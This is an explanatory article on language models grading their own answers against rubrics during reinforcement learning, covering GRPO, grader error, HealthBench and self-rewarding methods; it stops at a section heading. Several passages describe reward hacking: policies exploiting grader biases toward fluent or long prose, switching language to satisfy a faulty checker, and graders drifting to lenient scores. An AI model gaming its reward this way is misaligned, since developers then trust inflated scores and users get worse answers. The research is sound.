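# Language models that grade their own answers against rubrics in reinforcement learning

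## How a written rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rating its attempts and making highly rated ones more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that can already write fluent text. The model answers prompts, some procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. What the model learns depends heavily on the procedure that produces the reward.

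For some tasks that procedure is simple. A program can compare the last line of a solution with the known result, or run code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it accounts for much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming. Other tasks have no answer key. If someone asks what to do about a headache that has lasted a week, thousands of different replies would be good, and a good reply may share most of its words with a dangerous one. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that measures that compare a text with a reference answer tend to agree poorly with people's preferences, since an answer can differ from the reference without being worse. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models is open-ended, such as advice,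 explanation, brainstorming and fiction.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for an answer, usually with points for each, and a second model can decide whether the answer meets each criterion. The model in training is called the policy. The model that checks answers is called the grader, though papers also call it the judge, the verifier or the generative reward model. In self-grading, the grader is the policy itself or a copy of it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues observe in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that a task with an answer key is a special case. Its rubric has one criterion, "matches the known answer", and a program can do the grading.

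### One training update

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user writes that their father, aged 62, has had a tight chest for an hour, and asks whether an antacid is worth trying. The rubric for this prompt has four criteria:

- the answer tells the user to call emergency services now (+5)
- it names the warning signs to look for, such as breathlessness or pain in the arm (+3)
- it uses short, plain sentences (+2)
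- it recommends waiting to see whether the pain passes (−4)

The policy first writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word with some randomness. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt and Motwani and colleagues used 8, but this example uses four. Answer A does everything right. Answer B directs the user to emergency services in plain words but leaves out the warning signs. Answer C lists the signs in plain words but then suggests waiting. Answer D lists the signs in dense medical prose and never mentions emergency services.

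The grader then receives the prompt, one answer and one criterion, and returns a verdict of met or not met. Four answers and four criteria make sixteen verdicts. A program adds the points of the criteria met, divides by the total of the positive points, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$S = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{points of the criteria met}}{\text{total positive points}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

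The positive points here total 10, so Answer C, which earns 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 point, scores 0.1. An answer that only recommended waiting would score −0.4, which is clipped to 0. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase their pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so no criterion has negative points. They also test a version in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Motwani and colleagues have the grader compare two answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

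A score of 0.7 means little on its own, because some prompts are easy and some rubrics are lenient. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a training method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, therefore compares each answer with the others in its group. The result is the advantage, the distance of a score from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

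The four scores have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of about 0.349, taken over the whole group as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). The last two columns of the table show the effect of a single grading mistake. Answer D ends with "seek appropriate care", and the grader wrongly credits it with the 5-point criterion.

| Answer | Criteria truly met | Score | Advantage | Score after the mistake | Advantage after the mistake |
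|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +3, +2 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| B | +5, +2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| C | +3, +2, −4 | 0.1 | −1.22 | 0.1 | −1.64 |
| D | +3 | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

In the final step, the algorithm raises the probability of every word fragment in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, but a cap limits how far the probabilities can move. The cycle then repeats with the next batch of prompts.

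The grader's mistake causes training to reinforce answer D, which leaves a possible heart attack untreated, instead of discouraging it. Training reinforces D three times as strongly as answer B, which tells the user to call for help. The mistake also changes the advantages of the three answers that the grader judged correctly, because all four advantages are calculated from the same average.

Only score differences within a group affect training. A grader that added 0.2 to every answer's score would change nothing, and a group in which all answers score the same gives no signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If three answers score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.51, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, which is larger than answer A's. So once the answers to a prompt have become nearly equal, a small grading error can change the policy as much as a real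 difference in quality. Motwani and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

The advantage is also a single number for the whole text, so training reinforces all of answer B even though it omits the warning signs. The policy learns to include them only over many groups in which answers with the signs repeatedly score higher than answers without them.

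### What grading errors do

No grader is perfect, so it would be useful to know which mistakes matter. Take a rubric with positive criteria only, and call an answer's true score S. When the answer meets a criterion, the grader says so with probability t, the hit rate. When the answer fails it, the grader credits it anyway with probability f, the false-credit rate. A share S of the points belongs to criteria that the answer meets, and those points come through at rate t; the other 1 − S come through at rate f. The expected score is therefore

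$$tS + f(1 - S) = f + (t - f)\,S$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, true scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.90, 0.69 and 0.41 on average. The scores are closer together and the lowest possible average rises from 0 to 0.2, but the order is the same. GRPO cancels the rise by subtracting the average score, and most of the narrowing by dividing by the standard deviation. A rather poor grader can therefore still give better answers higher rewards on average, provided that t exceeds f and both rates are the same for every answer.

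The remaining problem is random error in the grades. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this error adds a term to an answer's gap from the group average, equal to the answer's own random error minus the group's average error. If that term is large enough, it can change the sign of the advantage. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and an answer's true score lies one standard deviation above the average of its group of four. Its advantage has the right sign about 88% of the time if the random errors are as large as the true spread among the answers, and about 72% of the time if they are twice as large. Across thousands of prompts these sign changes largely cancel, so their effect is to slow training. The distortion of the scale can also be undone. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models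 a pass-or-fail checker by the same two error rates and derives a corrected reward that is right on average.

Negative criteria change the constant but not the slope, as long as no score reaches the clipping limits. Clipping at zero can inflate the average score of bad answers, because it removes errors that would push them below zero but keeps errors in their favour. If error rates differ between criteria, each criterion's effective weight is its points multiplied by its own t − f. For example, if the grader is poor at recognising the 5-point criterion (t − f = 0.1) and excellent at recognising the 2-point one (t − f = 0.9), the effective weights are 0.5 and 1.8. Training then favours plain sentences over the emergency call, the reverse of what the rubric's author intended.

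The serious harm comes from errors that depend on how an answer is written. Suppose that confident, fluent prose raises the false-credit rate from f to f + d. The expected score then rises by d(1 − S). A perfect answer gains nothing, because it has no unmet criteria to be falsely credited for, and the worst answers gain most. The policy gets this bonus every time it writes that way, so averaging cannot remove it and GRPO steadily reinforces the style. This is one route to reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that, for graders in general, averaging several runs reduces the fluctuation between them but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

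Systematic grading errors are well documented. In the cases that *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines, model graders were too generous to mathematical solutions with plausible reasoning or a correct result, and sometimes identified the student's key mistake but awarded the marks anyway. Wolfe lists favouring longer answers among the known biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, describes policies that began answering in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected answers in English.

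That synthesis also suggests that the reassuring half of the derivation holds only partly in practice. Errors that the policy cannot turn into reward do behave much like noise. But judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. The formula would allow progress well below 81%. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that real mistakes are rarely independent and equally likely for every answer, and an accuracy figure counts harmless errors and systematic ones alike.

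Self-grading is especially vulnerable to misconceptions that the policy and its grader share. If the policy believes something false about a drug and the copy grading it believes the same, answers that state the falsehood may earn points that correct answers miss. *Checking the Checkers* reports a related test on mathematics, in which wrong reference answers came from the model's own errors. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all were. Self-preference, a grader's tendency to overrate its own answers more than those of other models, is less of a concern if it adds a uniform bonus for the policy's own style. That bonus would cancel out of the advantage because the same policy wrote every answer in the group.

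### HealthBench and the measurement of graders

Measuring how often a grader errs requires verdicts from people who know the subject. Most of this research relies on HealthBench, a benchmark that supplies such verdicts for medicine. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric from physicians. Ye and colleagues count an average of 11 criteria per conversation, so grading four answers to one prompt takes about 44 verdicts. Researchers compare strong models on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. No frontier model had scored above 50% on it when Ye and colleagues wrote in 2025. The standard grader for HealthBench is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

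HealthBench also tests the graders by comparing a model's met or not-met verdicts with those of physicians and reporting the agreement as a macro-F1 score. For "met" verdicts, F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". Averaging the two lowers the score of a grader that can look accurate just by favoring the more common verdict. If physicians consider 70% of criteria met, a grader that always replies "met" is right 70% of the time, but its F1 for "not met" is zero and its macro-F1 is only about 0.41.

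Ye and colleagues ran the test on a range of models. GPT-4.1 had the highest macro-F1, 0.709, followed closely by two large open models, Kimi-K2-Instruct (0.693) and Qwen3-235B-Instruct (0.681). The much smaller Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B reached 0.670 and 0.627. These narrow gaps are encouraging for anyone who wants a model to grade itself, though even the best grader is some way from full agreement with the physicians. Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish random disagreements from patterned ones, and by the derivation above, that distinction decides whether training goes wrong. Two graders with the same macro-F1 could therefore have very different effects on a policy.

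In another comparison from the same study, three graders scored Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147, Kimi-K2-Instruct 0.250, and Qwen3-32B itself 0.288. Ye and colleagues attribute the differences to evaluation errors, with weaker graders giving higher marks. False credit would inflate scores in this way on hard questions, where most criteria are unmet and many could be wrongly marked as met. Self-preference could also contribute, and three scores are too few to separate the two effects. Either way, a HealthBench score can be interpreted only if its grader is named, and a claim of improvement is much stronger when a reference grader confirms it, meaning a stronger or independent model that took no part in the training.

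### Three choices of grader

Papers use phrases such as "self-rewarding" and "self-improvement" for arrangements that work quite differently.

A live self-grader is the policy in its current state. The same weights write the answers and then, under a different instruction, grade them. After the update, the new weights do both. Ye and colleagues used this setup in their medical experiment at Ant Group. It needs no second model, and if training happens to make the policy better at judging answers, the reward becomes more accurate too. But the grading standard isn't fixed, so the grader may drift, gradually becoming more lenient overall or about particular things. Drift can't be detected from the reward curve, because a rising reward may come from better answers or from more lenient grading.

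A frozen self-grader is a saved copy of the starting model that grades answers throughout training. Motwani and colleagues use one in their work on fiction, as does Meta's experiment on research plans. Because the grader doesn't change, rewards from the start and end of training are comparable. But its weaknesses also persist, so the policy has all of training to learn to exploit them. Motwani and colleagues show this with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, while the trained model's win rate against the original showed no consistent improvement.

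The remaining option is to use a different model as the grader. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A grader that is stronger than the policy acts as a teacher, since its grades can provide knowledge that the policy lacks. This makes it useful, but it also means that gains from training with such a grader are not evidence that a model can improve by grading its own answers.

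It can be hard to tell whether a model is grading itself. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise texts, using a grader of the same size. They do not call this strict self-improvement, because the grader was the general instruction-following version of the model, while the model being trained started from a version already trained to summarise.

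### Why a model might grade better than it writes

The usual explanation for how a model can grade its own answers is that checking can be easier than producing. A reader, for example, can recognise a good story without being able to write one. Without this difference, self-grading would seem circular, because one would expect a model that knew answer D lacked the most important advice to have included it.

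*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers and rates them, and the gap is the average true quality of the answers it rates highly minus the average for all its answers. A positive gap means that the model's ratings contain information which training could pass back to it. Improvement also requires that the answers vary in quality, since otherwise selecting among them achieves nothing, and that the update moves the model towards the selected answers.

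Song and colleagues measured the gap mostly on mathematics problems with known solutions, using 128 answers per problem. For the smallest models, including Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, it was zero or negative under nearly every method of rating. With suitable methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the amount of computation used in the model's original training. Most models did not improve themselves on questions that call for retrieving a fact, which makes sense because a model that does not know a date can hardly recognise it. When the researchers repeated the cycle of rating and training, the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less diverse.

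Motwani and colleagues looked for the same gap in fiction. A model wrote N stories for one prompt, compared every pair, and chose the story that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as outside judge, preferred these choices to single unselected stories more than half the time from N = 2 onwards. The preference grew with N and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for one with 4 billion. The researchers also exploited the gap to train the 4-billion-parameter model, with a frozen copy of it as the grader. The grader compared stories in pairs, using a rubric that gained a criterion every hundred steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. Their judgments are stronger evidence than GPT-5.2's because they don't depend on a language model's preferences.

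When only the grader sees a prompt-specific rubric, it has knowledge that the writer lacks, which is not true in either account of the gap. This is probably the best reason to expect self-grading to work. The policy must know that an hour of chest tightness in a 62-year-old man is an emergency to write answer A, but the same model can grade the answer just by checking whether it tells the user to call emergency services. A physician has already put the medical judgement into the rubric, so grading is close to reading comprehension. Over many updates, the reward carries the physician's knowledge into a policy that never sees the rubric while writing. The model therefore improves by using a standard from outside, even though it grades its own answers.

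Gunjal and colleagues offer some support for this. They took physician-approved answers from HealthBench, made a deliberately damaged version of each, and had graders of various sizes score both. Graders of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest gained the most. But a criterion such as "gives the correct dose for a child of this weight" still requires medical knowledge, and Wolfe notes that model judges struggle with answers to questions they could not solve themselves. Access to a rubric hidden from the answering model therefore helps the grader less when more of the criteria require such knowledge.

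### From constitutions to rubrics

Training a model on its own assessments of answers against written standards goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic project to make an assistant harmless without human labels for harm. The standard was a "constitution" of about ten principles in ordinary language. In the first stage, the model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer against a principle, and rewrote it; the researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a separate preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward. They named this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

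The parts of the later method already appear here in a looser form. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at two levels of detail. The constitution applies to every prompt, and the rubric is the constitution made specific to one prompt. A grader judging a reply to the man with the tight chest gets much more guidance from "tells the user to call emergency services now" than from "avoid harmful advice".

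Lee and colleagues then tested whether AI feedback could match human feedback. Their baseline for summaries was a model that had learned from example summaries but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. People preferred the model trained on AI feedback to this baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. In a direct comparison, the two trained models came out even. Lee and colleagues also tried a method without a preference model, which they call direct AI feedback. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating is the reward. For helpful dialogue, the grader was a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, so this was an early form of self-grading, though without a rubric for each prompt. People preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

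The small PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for the largest version. Direct training with that small model as grader still produced summaries that people preferred to the baseline's 74% of the time, which fits the derivation above fairly well. Human labellers agree with one another on only 73–77% of these pairs, so 62.7% is better than it looks and is not comparable to accuracy on tasks with a single right answer.

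*Rubrics as Rewards* introduced prompt-specific lists of criteria in 2025. Gunjal and colleagues had stronger OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, using a reference answer for each, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a plain rating from 1 to 10 as its reward. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well because they missed what each prompt required. In a further experiment on held-out HealthBench conversations, model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones when the model had reference answers. Training with the plain rating led to a score of 23.9%, compared with 32.0% for model-written rubrics without reference answers, 34.8% for human-written rubrics, and 35.9% for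 model-written rubrics based on reference answers. In the main comparison, however, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the test, so some of the 31% may reflect skill at satisfying that grader.

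## The 2024 self-rewarding experiments with one general rubric

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, grade its own answers with the same rubric for every prompt. The following year, *Rubrics as Rewards* introduced separate criteria for each prompt. Later systems, such as Ant Group's medical experiment, replaced both the general rubric and the training algorithm, but the 2024 experiments and their successors exposed several ways self-grading goes wrong.

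The rubric is worth up to five points. An answer earns one point for being relevant and another for addressing a substantial part of the question. It earns a third for answering the basics usefully, a fourth for being well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth for expert content tailored to the question, with nothing superfluous. The grader writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. An early version of the model put two answers in the same order as human raters 65.1% of the time when it added up points this way, but only 26.6% of the time when it chose among five described levels of quality. The lower figure is well below the 50% expected by chance, probably because the model gave many answers the same score.

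The rubric is the same for every prompt. It has no point for telling the father with the tight chest to call emergency services, for example, so the grader lacks the advantage that a physician's hidden criteria would give it.

The researchers first trained the model on 3,200 good human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked the answers. To teach the model to grade, they had a version of it score ranked answers from the collection and kept only the gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. This gave 1,630 training examples, each with a justification and a score.

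Then, in each round of self-rewarding, a separate Llama 2 chat model supplied new prompts, and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy graded every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless they tied. The grader was the policy as it stood at the start of the round, so this live self-grader changed between rounds but not within one.

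### Direct Preference Optimization

The training method was Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It trains a model on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. A frozen earlier version of the model serves as a reference, and DPO looks at how much more or less likely each answer has become relative to it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

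π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the reference. If the model starts out identical to the reference, the expression in brackets is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred answer 100 times as likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely. The expression becomes 0.92, σ rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.34. Changes of this size are modest for a long text, whose probability is the product of hundreds of probabilities, one for each word or part of a word. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ, so it weakens as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

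DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair of answers scored 5 and 1 counts as much as a pair scored 3.3 and 3.0, even though the order of the second pair may be an accident of grading. Still, having rejected answers seems to matter. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers that it had given full marks, with no rejected answers, they found no improvement.

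DPO also provides a second way to grade answers, without a rubric or a written verdict. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is high for answers that training has made more likely, so it works as an implicit reward. Several of the later experiments use this reward.

### What improved over the rounds

Yuan and colleagues count the supervised training on human data as the first of their three iterations, so DPO ran only twice. It used 3,964 pairs to produce the model M2 and 6,942 to produce M3. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers tested grading on held-out Open Assistant answers.

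| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Pairs ordered as by humans | Complete rankings matched | Rank correlation with humans | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.253 | – |
| M1 (plus grading examples) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.279 | 1,092 |
| M2 (after one round of DPO) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.331 | 1,552 |
| M3 (after two rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.349 | 2,552 |

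The win rate doubled. In a small blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers themselves also preferred each successive model by a wider margin over a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. The models improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. The training also had some outside supervision from Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared the new answers with earlier ones every 200 steps to help decide when to stop.

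The last column of the table is a reason for caution, since model judges tend to favour longer answers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Its ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds of DPO, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, only rose from 23.5% to 24.0%, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from length. Yuan and colleagues did not report the corrected figure for Llama 2, so it is unclear how much of the doubling would remain after this correction.

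Most of the model's improvement at grading came from the human-checked grading examples, which accounted for 13.6 of the 16.6-point rise in pairwise agreement with humans. The two rounds of DPO added the other 3.0 points. This gain is small but interesting because the preference pairs contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including the instruction to grade. However, the test used answers from people, so it does not establish that the model also became better at grading its own answers.

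The loop depended heavily on the grading examples. Without them, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. Most potential pairs were unusable, leaving 541 for the first round and 429 for the next. The resulting models performed far worse than those trained with the examples.

### Training the grader as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, proposed that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model only to write answers. If the model's answers improve but its grading does not, the grades become less useful and the model may learn to exploit them. To address this, the paper gave the same model a third role, the meta-judge, in which it compares its own gradings.

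The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after training it on the same kind of grading examples. For each prompt, the model wrote seven answers and graded each one eleven times. The average grades produced preference pairs of answers, as before. To produce preference pairs of gradings, the researchers took the answer whose grades varied most. The meta-judge compared that answer's gradings two at a time, in both orders, and chose the one that applied the rubric more accurately. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these choices into a ranking, and the best and worst gradings formed a DPO pair. To limit answer length, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

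They compared this with ordinary self-rewarding under the same length control. The table's middle columns show the model's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs where GPT-4 had a clear preference. For the last two columns, the model ranked seven answers, and GPT-4 compared the model's highest-ranked answer with its lowest-ranked one. The original Llama model wrote the answers in both tests, and the figures exclude ties.

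| Round | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary | With meta-judge | Agreement on GPT-4's pairs, ordinary | With meta-judge | Agreement on the model's own pairs, ordinary | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 55.9% | 61.2% | 72.7% | 76.8% |
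| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 53.1% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 79.3% |

The policy ended about four points higher with the meta-judge than without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, it scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

The evidence that the ordinary grader stagnates is mixed. On GPT-4's pairs, its agreement stays between 53% and 58% with no upward trend, but the test had only 170 pairs, so chance alone can move a figure by about four points. On the model's own highest and lowest choices, which are closer to how training pairs arise, the ordinary grader improved from 59.6% to 78.4% without training in grading and nearly matched the trained grader. The policy's largest lead also appeared in the fourth round, although the researchers trained the grader only in the first two.

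Biases in the meta-judge were one obstacle to training the grader further. The meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. By then it was rewarding high scores rather than accurate ones, so the grader learned to give higher scores. Over two rounds, the average score the grader gave to answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Because that model stayed the same throughout, the increase came from drift in the grader, not from better writing.

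Good and excellent answers become hard to separate because a scale that ends at 5 leaves little room above 4.7. A uniform rise in scores would have been harmless. The grader partly made up for the lack of room by awarding 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, even though its instructions allowed only whole points.

### Errors that accumulate in the preference pairs

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to the preference pairs. DPO training requires one answer in each pair to be labeled the winner, even when both are equally good, so the model learns arbitrary preferences as firmly as justified ones. The updated model then labels the next round's pairs, so its mistakes can compound.

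Their method, also called CREAM, checks whether the model's preferences stay the same from one round to the next. The current model and the previous one each rank five answers to a prompt, which gives ten pairs to compare. If the two rankings agree on eight of the ten, the consistency rate is 0.8. Averaging over all prompts gives a single rate C for the whole round, and the training loss becomes

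$$C \times \text{loss}(\text{pair}) + (1 - C) \times \text{loss}(\text{pair with the labels swapped})$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers. With this loss, widening the gap stops helping once σ reaches C, so at a rate of 0.8 the model learns to favour the winner with 80% confidence.

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They considered these too weak to grade from written instructions, so they had the models rank answers by DPO's implicit reward, without a rubric. The researchers also tried prompted grading, as in the original method. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics. The benchmark questions have known answers, so the scores don't depend on a model's judgment.

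| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, implicit reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM, implicit reward | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Self-rewarding, prompted grading | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 | – | – | – |
| CREAM, prompted grading | 80.24 | 80.18 | 80.59 | – | – | – |

The first row is some of the clearest evidence that repeated self-rewarding can damage a model. Accuracy peaked after one round of DPO and had fallen by more than 12 points four rounds later, a decline that CREAM prevented. In the lower rows, which are more relevant to rubrics, prompted self-grading made the model worse immediately, and CREAM did little more than return it to its starting level.

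It is less certain that CREAM works for the reason Wang and colleagues give. If ambiguous pairs cause the damage, a separate consistency rate for each prompt should help more than one rate for the whole round, because it would weaken only the doubtful pairs. That variant reached an accuracy of 82.24 at M3, against 83.37 for the single rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise, which is plausible because each rate rests on ten comparisons. They also report an average rate of 0.39 for the first round. Any rate below one half tilts training towards the answer the model ranked last, yet accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, so correct labels can't fully explain the improvement, at least in that round. Gentler training may be part of the explanation, since multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by 0.25 raised accuracy at M3 from 80.71 to 81.32.

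### Agreement between a model's own signals

Zhou and colleagues compared a model's prompted verdict on which of two answers is better with the same model's implicit DPO reward. In Mistral-7B, trained by the original self-rewarding method, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected from random choices.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the prompted grader alone. Its accuracy was about 50% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. A grader that guesses will disagree with any other signal half the time, however good that signal is.

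The remedy was to train the two signals to agree and to use a pair for DPO only when they did. A short calculation explains why agreement can help. If two signals are right with probabilities p and q and make their errors independently, then a verdict on which they agree is right with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

If two signals are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If one signal is no better than chance, agreement adds nothing, and the result is only as accurate as the other signal. Agreement also adds little when both signals tend to make the same mistakes, which is a real possibility when they come from the same weights. CREAM may have the same problem, because successive versions of a model can make the same mistake.

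Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds with 4,000 pairs each, and the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The original method finished at 10.7%, and training with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward, finished at 15.9%. The researchers also used four versions of the grading prompt, to reduce sensitivity to wording and order, and penalized length. When they repeated the final round, starting from 18.5%, the model reached 22.7% without the agreement training and 22.4% without the selection of pairs. Neither part was essential to the gain in that round, although the starting model had already gone through two rounds with both.

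### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, present what they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. In their analysis the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

An answer earns a high reward if the model was already likely to write it, so training makes likely answers more likely. No grader reads the answer, and there is no rubric. Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose with probability 60% and the right one with probability 40%. If training is exact and β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The probability of the wrong dose rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

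The main theorem concerns this growth in confidence. It limits the share of prompts on which the model, after T rounds with n pairs each, still gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

$$\frac{K + D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \quad\text{where}\quad K = c^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad D_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+(nc)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

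The term K does not depend on the number of rounds, while D_T shrinks as T grows. The number κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer. The theorem assumes that c, the lowest probability the model assigns to its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, is above zero. It also assumes a positive gap γ between the log-probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up, a small β, and a family of models that contains the ideal solution to the training problem. None of these assumptions requires the favourite answer to be correct, so with δ at 0.05, the model that gives the wrong dose 96% of the time counts as a success.

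The guarantee is also weak for long answers. If a favourite answer has 200 word fragments and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, n would have to exceed a billion for the formula to give a limit below 100%, but Yuan and colleagues trained on only a few thousand pairs per round.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the influence of the starting model, the term with κ₀, shrinks exponentially over the rounds. They also prove that a single round can fail in hard cases when κ₀ is large compared with n, so they consider repetition essential. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the one that remains, and if the starting model is unsure, the limit stays weak however many rounds follow.

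This is consistent with the collapse that Wang and colleagues measured, since a model can become more confident while its accuracy falls. The theorem also does not directly cover rubric verdicts. A reward equal to the policy's own log-probability always favours the likelier answer, but a grader with a rubric can score a rare answer above a more likely one, and training can then move the policy away from a common mistake.

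## Self-grading in the training of released models

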